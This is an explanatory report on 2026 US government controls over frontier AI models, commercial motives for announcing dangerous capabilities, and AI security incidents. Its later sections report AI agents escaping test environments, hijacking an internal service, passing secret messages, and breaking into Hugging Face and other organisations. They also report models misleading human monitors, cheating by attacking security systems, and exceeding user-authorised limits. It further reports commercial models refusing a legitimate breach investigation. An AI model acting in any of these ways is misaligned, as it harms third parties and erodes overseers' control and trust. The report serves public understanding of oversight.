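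An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that in a 1 p.m. call the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the bypass was limited and did not seriously threaten security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him, "You're making the wrong decision." The two sides disagree about how much chance Anthropic had to respond, but both say officials turned to legal powers after the company declined their request.

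In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. He wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might get hold of the models. Anthropic complained that he gave no specifics.

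The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, and users lost Fable at about 10 p.m. Anthropic told the public that day what the government had ordered and why the company disagreed. There is no sign that officials had asked it to keep quiet, although Commerce normally sends such letters in confidence.

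On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the standoff lasted 18 days. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

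Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes some of the steps the company took to restore access to its models. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, dedicated research teams, and computing power for testing. Some of these commitments continued earlier work, so not all of them were made in exchange for lifting the controls.

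Anthropic also promised to show the government its threat intelligence reports, which describe how people misuse its models, before publishing them. This resembles the cryptographers' practice of sending manuscripts to the NSA. Seeing a report early gives officials a chance to request changes or a delay, though Anthropic did not promise to agree.

The suspension harmed others too. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, claiming that losing access had significantly harmed its business, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the decision undermined the government's programme to promote American AI abroad. He told Axios, in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), that officials had shown they were willing to remove the country's best models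 from all foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly".

### Was access to Fable an export?

Commerce may not have had the power it used. American export law covers sending technology abroad and "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign national. But a person who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and that it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

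Commerce could reply that a foreign company might ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. According to the essay, this argument is doubtful because the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The letter also applied to foreign nationals from every country, although a rule it relied on covers only military intelligence users from particular countries.

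Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. Commerce had imposed the restriction through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. Commerce seeks sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments on licence applications, but does not need it for such a letter. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) to ask what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily.

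Anthropic did not sue, although it probably had the strongest claim. HSF Kramer suggested that cooperation might get better results than litigation. Legion's lawsuit raised the question anyway, but lifting the controls may have made it harder for Legion to get a ruling.

### The dispute over security research

Security researchers look for flaws in software so that its owners can fix them, and attackers look for the same flaws. The administration maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic replied that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which Fable's safeguards blocked as an extra precaution. Anthropic also said that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results.

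Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but some outside experts agreed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and thought they concerned defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had spoken to technical staff involved and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. The administration portrayed an outside researcher Anthropic had consulted as a "radical Democrat".

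Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter, organised by Stamos, asking the administration to lift the restrictions. According to AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), they wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks." They argued that it was dangerous to remove the best defensive tools without a good reason while adversaries were advancing.

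Nobody had written down what kinds of security research a public model could help with. Developers had to guess from what had happened to Anthropic, and a cautious one might remove abilities that defenders used. In a small example of this, Anthropic's new classifier made Fable less useful for some harmless work. Stamos went further, telling Axios that the government had set "a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". That was too sweeping, since Fable came back within three weeks.

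Anthropic then began drafting a written standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed scoring a bypass on four things:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easy it is to find

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first. A common scale would give officials a clearer basis for deciding when to intervene, but the companies writing it would also sell the models rated on it.

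### The limits on GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that they were the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

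OpenAI agreed and acknowledged the request in the model's system card. Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". Axios's source said officials had acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had been working with the officials on the release since before Anthropic's suspension, so it may well have accepted some limits even without that example.

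OpenAI gave up a few weeks of broad sales while competing with other American developers and with increasingly capable Chinese models. It probably lost fewer sales by waiting than it would have at another time, because Fable, one of its main competitors, was off the market until 1 July. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, publicly objected to restricting access to advanced models. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he wrote that Trump had declared a pro-innovation strategy a year earlier and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril."

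The government's role in choosing partners then seems to have grown. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves who could use their most capable cyber models. In July, The Next Web cited unnamed sources who said the companies now needed the government's approval for their lists of users. If the sources were right, officials were claiming a veto that the executive order does not give them. The order mentions only collaboration in selecting partners.

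### The unpublished testing framework

The agencies finished the testing framework by their deadline of 1 August. Three days later, officials discussed it in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune reported that some smaller companies also attended, but a source cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) said that only a handful of firms were in the room for the briefing on the framework. According to Semafor, officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework but planned a public event later that month to promote it.

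Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. What the public knows about its terms comes from unnamed sources.

| Question | Reported answer |
|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, though officials had clearly defined neither term |
| When does a developer submit one? | Up to 30 days before release, as close to launch-ready as possible |
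| Who reviews it? | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| How does the government keep it secure? | In high-security environments that log access in detail |
| Are open-weight models covered? | Apparently not |

One reported term is that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the term would restrict how a company used its model internally before release. The word could also mean government employees, since the executive order asks for protection against insiders who might misuse their access.

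The main argument for secrecy is that early review gives the government a head start in cyber defence. A column in Semafor argued that seeing new models first could be valuable for attacking and defending computer systems, and that the government would want to keep such work private. A US official said, according to AP, that Anthropic's Mythos model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a test, though this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. If officials find such flaws before others can use the model, they have time to fix them. Publishing the threshold for a covered model might also reveal to adversaries what the government finds hard to defend against, or help a developer keep a model just below the threshold.

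These are good reasons to keep test results and benchmarks secret, but weaker reasons to hide who must submit a model, how long a review takes, and how a company can become a trusted partner. The order calls for a classified benchmarking process but not a classified framework. Britain's D-Notice committee similarly publishes its standing notices but keeps its advice on individual stories confidential.

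The Semafor column also conceded that secret tests would not inspire confidence in drugs or cars, but argued that the government did not yet have much of a safety test to hide because nobody knew how to certify a model as safe. If so, publishing the procedures would reveal little.

Critics also objected that developers could not volunteer for a process they did not understand. According to Semafor, companies outside the briefings might not take part because they knew too little about the terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". This overstates what the order authorises, but it describes the position of a company that expects trouble if it launches without a review.

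The secrecy could also favour established companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 groups from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the document, arguing that everyone outside the biggest developers is working without knowing what it says. The effects of leaving out open-weight models are less certain. Their developers avoid a review and may catch up with the leaders faster, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. The framework also does not cover the Chinese open-weight models that most worry officials in Washington.

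The public also cannot check how the reviews work. CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results or say who had taken part, but Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that helped lead the 25 groups, said of the framework that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work "if only tech companies know what's in" it. Representative Lori Trahan wanted advanced AI to be overseen by a civilian agency whose work people could see and question.

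The administration appears not to have published the framework by early December 2026, and it had declined to release key documents after a lawsuit in September. It did release the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that the signatories promised internal controls and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that a meeting on 3 December set dates for some of these promises. The Accord is separate from the framework and does not give the terms on which the government tests models before release.

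### The request about British testers

Politico reported on 24 September that ONCD was also behind the request to keep new models from UK AISI. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to review models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint.

If so, the policy had not stopped Britain from testing earlier models. UK AISI helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June release, and it tested Mythos 5 in July. But the request was for British testers to wait, so the policy could have existed all along if American testers had always gone first. The effect of a wait on Britain depends on the timing. If the US review takes 30 days and the developer releases the model immediately afterwards, UK AISI cannot test it before release.

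Anthropic and OpenAI handled pre-release testing by UK AISI differently that month. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only to American organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says UK AISI was left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote in his letter to the parliamentary committee that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

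It is unclear whether Anthropic obeyed the White House and OpenAI defied it. The request, whose date nobody has published, may have come after the British tests of Astra. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra to the US review, so the company could also have let American testers finish first. ITPro links the request to new models that both companies launched on 22 September. If the request concerned only those models, it cannot explain why Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier.

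The export controls on Mythos 5 may be a better explanation. In late June Lutnick allowed only listed organisations to use the model. When he lifted the controls four days later, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other domestic and international partners. It used similar language about Mythos 5.1, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's report. Anthropic apparently kept consulting officials about foreign users after it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

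According to Enikos, the companies had to choose between withholding models from one of the world's best-resourced government testers and displeasing the Trump White House. Keeping British testers waiting could also hurt the companies, because UK AISI had found weaknesses in both companies' earlier models. The timing was awkward for Britain because Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations that week, promoting the institute as a leader in AI regulation and safety. Business Standard reported that British officials played down the effect. But some had earlier told the Financial Times that Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 pointed to a "wider protectionist shift".

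The White House could also cite the 2023 Bletchley statement, in which governments claimed a growing role in testing models developed in their own countries.

### How export controls change a voluntary request

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. No law required companies to go through the review, but Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, answered that they now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

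A developer can take the possibility of a restriction seriously even if it doesn't expect one. Commerce can send an "is informed" letter within hours of a disagreement, and the letter can take effect at once. If the company has already launched its model, customers who depend on it lose service. Even if a court rules that Commerce exceeded its powers, rivals may have released better models by then. A company that delays a launch at the government's request loses some sales, but it can plan for the delay.

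Cooperating early also does not guarantee that a developer will avoid later controls. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before it released Fable, and still received the letter three days after the release. Other developers therefore have a reason to seek clear approval before launching, even though the White House says it does not give any.

To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider factors such as an official's regulatory power and any mention of adverse consequences. These factors point to different answers for the four episodes.

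| Episode | Officials' power over the company | Consequence mentioned | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to Anthropic on 12 June | Commerce claimed power to restrict the models | Licensing restrictions, reportedly | Anthropic refused, then obeyed a formal order |
| GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices asked, and Lutnick also spoke to Altman | None reported | OpenAI agreed but called it a poor long-term model |
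| Testing framework | Several agencies run it, and Commerce controls exports | Kessler referred publicly to export tools | The companies briefed in August agreed |
| British testers | ONCD asked | None reported | Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasons are unclear |

The calls to Anthropic look most like coercion. The legality of the threat depends partly on whether export law covers access to a model. If it does, Lutnick could argue that officials were warning Anthropic about a lawful restriction. If it does not, the officials acted more like the Rhode Island commission in *Bantam Books*, which had no power to ban the books it listed. The request about GPT-5.6 would be harder to challenge on the known facts, because an official's power and a recent example do not amount to a stated threat.

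A company would also have to show that the government was suppressing speech. In all four episodes, officials were trying to control who could use or test a model, and when. They could say they were regulating a product for security reasons. Legion argued in its lawsuit that Anthropic's models and their answers count as "informational materials", a category that one export-related law protects from some controls. A threat meant to make a developer remove a finding from its system card would be easier to challenge under the First Amendment, because the card is a published document about the company's own research.

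## Commercial reasons to announce dangerous capabilities

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, which it was about to release, was the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. The announcement risked alarming officials and revealed OpenAI's progress to rivals, but it also showed customers and investors that the company had built a remarkable model.

Attacking a browser takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing large programs, work that businesses pay for. A warning that a model can carry out such attacks is therefore also evidence of its commercial value. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's advances in coding and cybersecurity had unsettled markets and attracted business customers. The same evidence may persuade investors that a company is ahead, and attract researchers who want to work on the strongest models. If the company also describes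 its safeguards, it can claim to be more responsible than its competitors and suggest rules based on what it already does.

Critics called OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model a publicity stunt, and some later announcements gave people reason to be suspicious. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing research that the keeper of a list of these problems had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Mathematicians could check that claim quickly, but a claim that a model is too dangerous to release is harder to check because outsiders usually can't use the model.

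### The Astra announcement

In August OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it told Axios that it was slowing the release. On 1 September it briefed reporters on the rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Astra launched within days, so it was in the news for several weeks before most people could use it.

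OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra succeeded much more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

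Most customers could not buy these abilities. OpenAI had measured the benchmark results using the access it gives approved defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme, and at launch only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, the ordinary version refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

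The same post also promoted Astra as a product. OpenAI called it "our most aligned model to date" and said it used far less text than GPT-5.6 Sol to do security work, which generally makes a model cheaper to run. One evaluation gave models very hard tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A business customer could conclude that Astra was stronger than its predecessor and easier to control.

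The Critical rating also imposed obligations on OpenAI. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical, even if the company never plans to release it. If OpenAI had wanted only publicity, it could have described the attacks and kept the rating at High. But OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical and decided whether its own safeguards were good enough, so it had a lot of control over how much the rating would require of it.

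OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and paused some training for two weeks, but it is unclear how much of this was due to the rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for tightening the company's safeguards: early evidence about Astra and a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI might have paused training because of the break-in alone.

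### What the companies stood to gain

Later that month, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned about advanced AI in general. Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the industry to slow down in a 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Associated Press asked experts, analysts and former government evaluators what the companies had to gain in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Those interviewed suggested that the companies wanted public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight, just before the US midterm elections and while both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

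Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the large companies were using safety to build a "moat" against smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and chipmakers. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk drew attention away from present dangers such as military AI. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, noted that the companies were choosing their own evaluators instead of asking for more oversight by his old agency. However, OpenAI had earlier called for CAISI to have more resources.

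Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. This makes it less likely that the company invented its concern for the share sale, although a sincere belief can also be good for business. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. That is more relevant to the charge of marketing than Anthropic's answer, because a pause in training costs money.

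None of the critics the Associated Press quoted produced internal documents about the companies' motives. A warning can be accurate whatever its motive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told the Associated Press that he feared AI could cause a catastrophe but thought the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to prevent one.

### Reasons to say less

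Warning about a dangerous capability can create legal trouble for a developer. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups claims that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A developer's published warnings could help such plaintiffs show that it knew of the danger. Staying silent is also legally risky, because a court might later learn that the company knew of a danger and warned nobody.

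Warnings can also annoy officials. President Trump called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" meant to help China. Anthropic told investors that its public positions on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions affecting its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. A developer may therefore displease some officials by calling for regulation and others by revealing what its model can do.

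Announcing a new capability also helps rivals, who learn that it is possible and can work towards it with more confidence.

### Anthropic's stock-market listing

On 1 June 2026, shortly after raising $65 billion privately at a valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed for a listing. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering, priced at $83 a share, raised a record $81.3 billion.

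Before selling shares to the American public, a company must describe the risks to its business in a filing called an S-1. Anthropic used 93 of its 335 pages to describe these risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that its models might resist being shut down, and that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if such a filing misstates or leaves out an important fact. This gave Anthropic's lawyers good reason to include every danger they could think of, so the warnings are weak evidence of either candour or salesmanship.

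Other parts of the filing were more reassuring to investors. The blogger thezvi concluded from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic also wrote that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic described frequent, overlapping releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Anthropic had released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay.

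Anthropic needs the revenue from new models. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its new shareholders cannot vote to speed up releases, because a company run by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes. But a falling share price would make employees poorer and new money harder to raise. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to "business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

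A listed company must publish regular reports, but it does not have to publish everything investors want to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the main antifraud rule to sue over silence alone. They must show that an omission made one of the company's statements misleading. A developer that praises a model's safety but leaves out a bad test result therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that says nothing about the model.

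### Results from unreleased models

Developers can also publicize the abilities of models they have not released. In September 2026 OpenAI said its models had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The following month it published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the same unreleased model, which it introduced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Rivals learned from the manuscripts that the September result was not a single lucky success. To estimate how strong the model was, they would also need to know how many problems it had failed to solve and how much computing power it had used.

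On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's listing, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician on its staff, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof as millions of lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, by Eisenstadt and Metz, quotes a mathematician at MIT who had run the check successfully and knew of at least three others who had. Mathematicians still had to confirm that the code stated the right theorem. James Maynard of Oxford University was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

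Alpöge may have used an unreleased version of Claude, though this is an inference. He did not say which version he used, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, but Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had credited an unreleased version with progress on the same problem. Alpöge's published timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, so competitors could see that a mathematician working with Claude had needed about six weeks. They could not see the cost or how much of the work depended on his guidance.

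The timing looked suspicious, and Alpöge called it "horrible". He had asked Amodei on the Sunday before the listing whether he could announce the proof, and wrote that "there was a constraint to respect". He did not explain the constraint, which may have come from the rules on what a company can say while selling shares. He also wrote that the cynical view of the timing was false. The facts partly support him. Anthropic would have gained more from the news before it set the share price on Wednesday, and on Friday morning the shares were falling towards $83.

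Two days later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures of a kind that developers usually treat as trade secrets. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he reported how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The measure is log-perplexity. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a text the model has not seen, testers take the probability the model gave to the correct token. They then average the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

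log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token)

N is the number of tokens, and a lower result is better. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the result. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki linked to it |
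|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model that OpenAI tried on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

These figures show more about hidden capability than a proof does, because they put released and unreleased models on one scale. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. It also shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later stages of training. A competitor could use this information to decide where to spend money, although the figures do not show how OpenAI made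 its improvements.

Most rivals cannot compare their models directly with OpenAI's, because OpenAI tested on its own private code. Microsoft, which had access to that code, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for one of its models, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Log-perplexity also does not measure anything a model gains after pretraining.

Pachocki acknowledged that he was helping competitors, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He wanted developers to agree on a limit, based partly on perplexity, that none would cross until they could monitor their models better. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggested two further motives: keeping OpenAI in the news and making it the reference for the industry. Those motives are compatible with his stated one.

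Commentators called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, but thezvi thought securities law might make this difficult. After its share sale, Anthropic was in a quiet period until 14 December, and investors could ask why an important number was missing from the S-1. Microsoft, a public company for decades, published its figure within days, so Anthropic's recent share sale is probably a bigger obstacle than its listing.

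### When caution cost money

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, does not fit well with the idea that warnings are only marketing. If they were, developers would publicise dangers that make their models look powerful, keep quiet about those that make them look defective, and avoid losing sales. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI dropped the planned launch in late September, on the eve of its developer conference, because the model had done worse in safety tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model had not reliably stayed within what users had authorised.

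OpenAI had promoted Astra that same month partly on its respect for such limits, so the news was embarrassing. OpenAI also lost a product launch in a competitive market, but the loss was limited because it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. It also had a commercial reason to wait, since a model that exceeded its instructions could have damaged customers' systems and brought lawsuits. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up some sales over a safety problem, but it does less to explain why the company publicised Astra's cyber abilities so energetically.

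Employees have described other problems that the companies had less reason to advertise. After Anthropic's listing, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Anthropic as saying that it might hold models back "even when it costs us", but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also reports that OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 for the first time that day, in premarket trading.

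## AI incidents of 2026: who told the public, when, and under what duty

A developer can win customers by announcing that its model is good at attacking software, but has much less to gain by admitting that the model has attacked someone's systems. In 2026 several developers found that models they were training or testing had entered outside computer systems. The developers had not intended this, and some took much longer than others to tell the people affected.

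### Dates and delays

All dates in the table are in 2026, and a dash marks an unknown date.

| Developer and system entered | Breach | Developer knew | Officials knew | Public knew | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | The Australian prime minister |
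| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google and Meta: tests run with the security firm Irregular | May (Google); — (Meta) | — | — | — | — |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States, and OpenAI's discovery to 11 August. Anthropic's dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), which attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. The date for Google is the least well supported because it comes from a line in a Ukrainian news item, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), which says that Google's Gemini model entered three real companies' systems.

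Only the two OpenAI cases have enough dates to show where the time went.

| Delay | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's discovery | 7 days | 54 days |
| From the discovery to telling the victim | Same day | 29 days |
| From telling the victim to the public learning of OpenAI's role | 1 day | 14 days |
| Total | 8 days | 97 days |

Anthropic published between 91 and 120 days after its first breach, depending on when in April the breach happened. Anthropic may not have noticed anything for some or most of that time.

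### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*). The company had told law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. It did not know whose model had powered the agents.

The company investigated without the developer's help. It wanted an AI model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI could not have kept the breach secret, because the company had its own evidence and had already made the breach public.

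OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd behaviour in one of its cybersecurity tests. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the attack.

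One day is fast, but OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them. OpenAI gave the chronology itself in a technical report on 26 August:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were using an internal software service to pass messages and move through the network. The staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the test.
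- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of that service. They told its supplier about the flaw the next day, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

The agents escaped again on 8 July. If OpenAI had warned in early July that agents were escaping from a test environment, other companies might have looked for them. But companies don't normally announce every fault in their test systems, and OpenAI could not have disclosed the Hugging Face breach before it happened.

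OpenAI released its account in instalments. On 28 July it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. At a security conference on 5 August it described the agents' secret message board, and three weeks later it published the technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis the same day. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May and June were outside that period, so the public mainly has OpenAI's own account of them.

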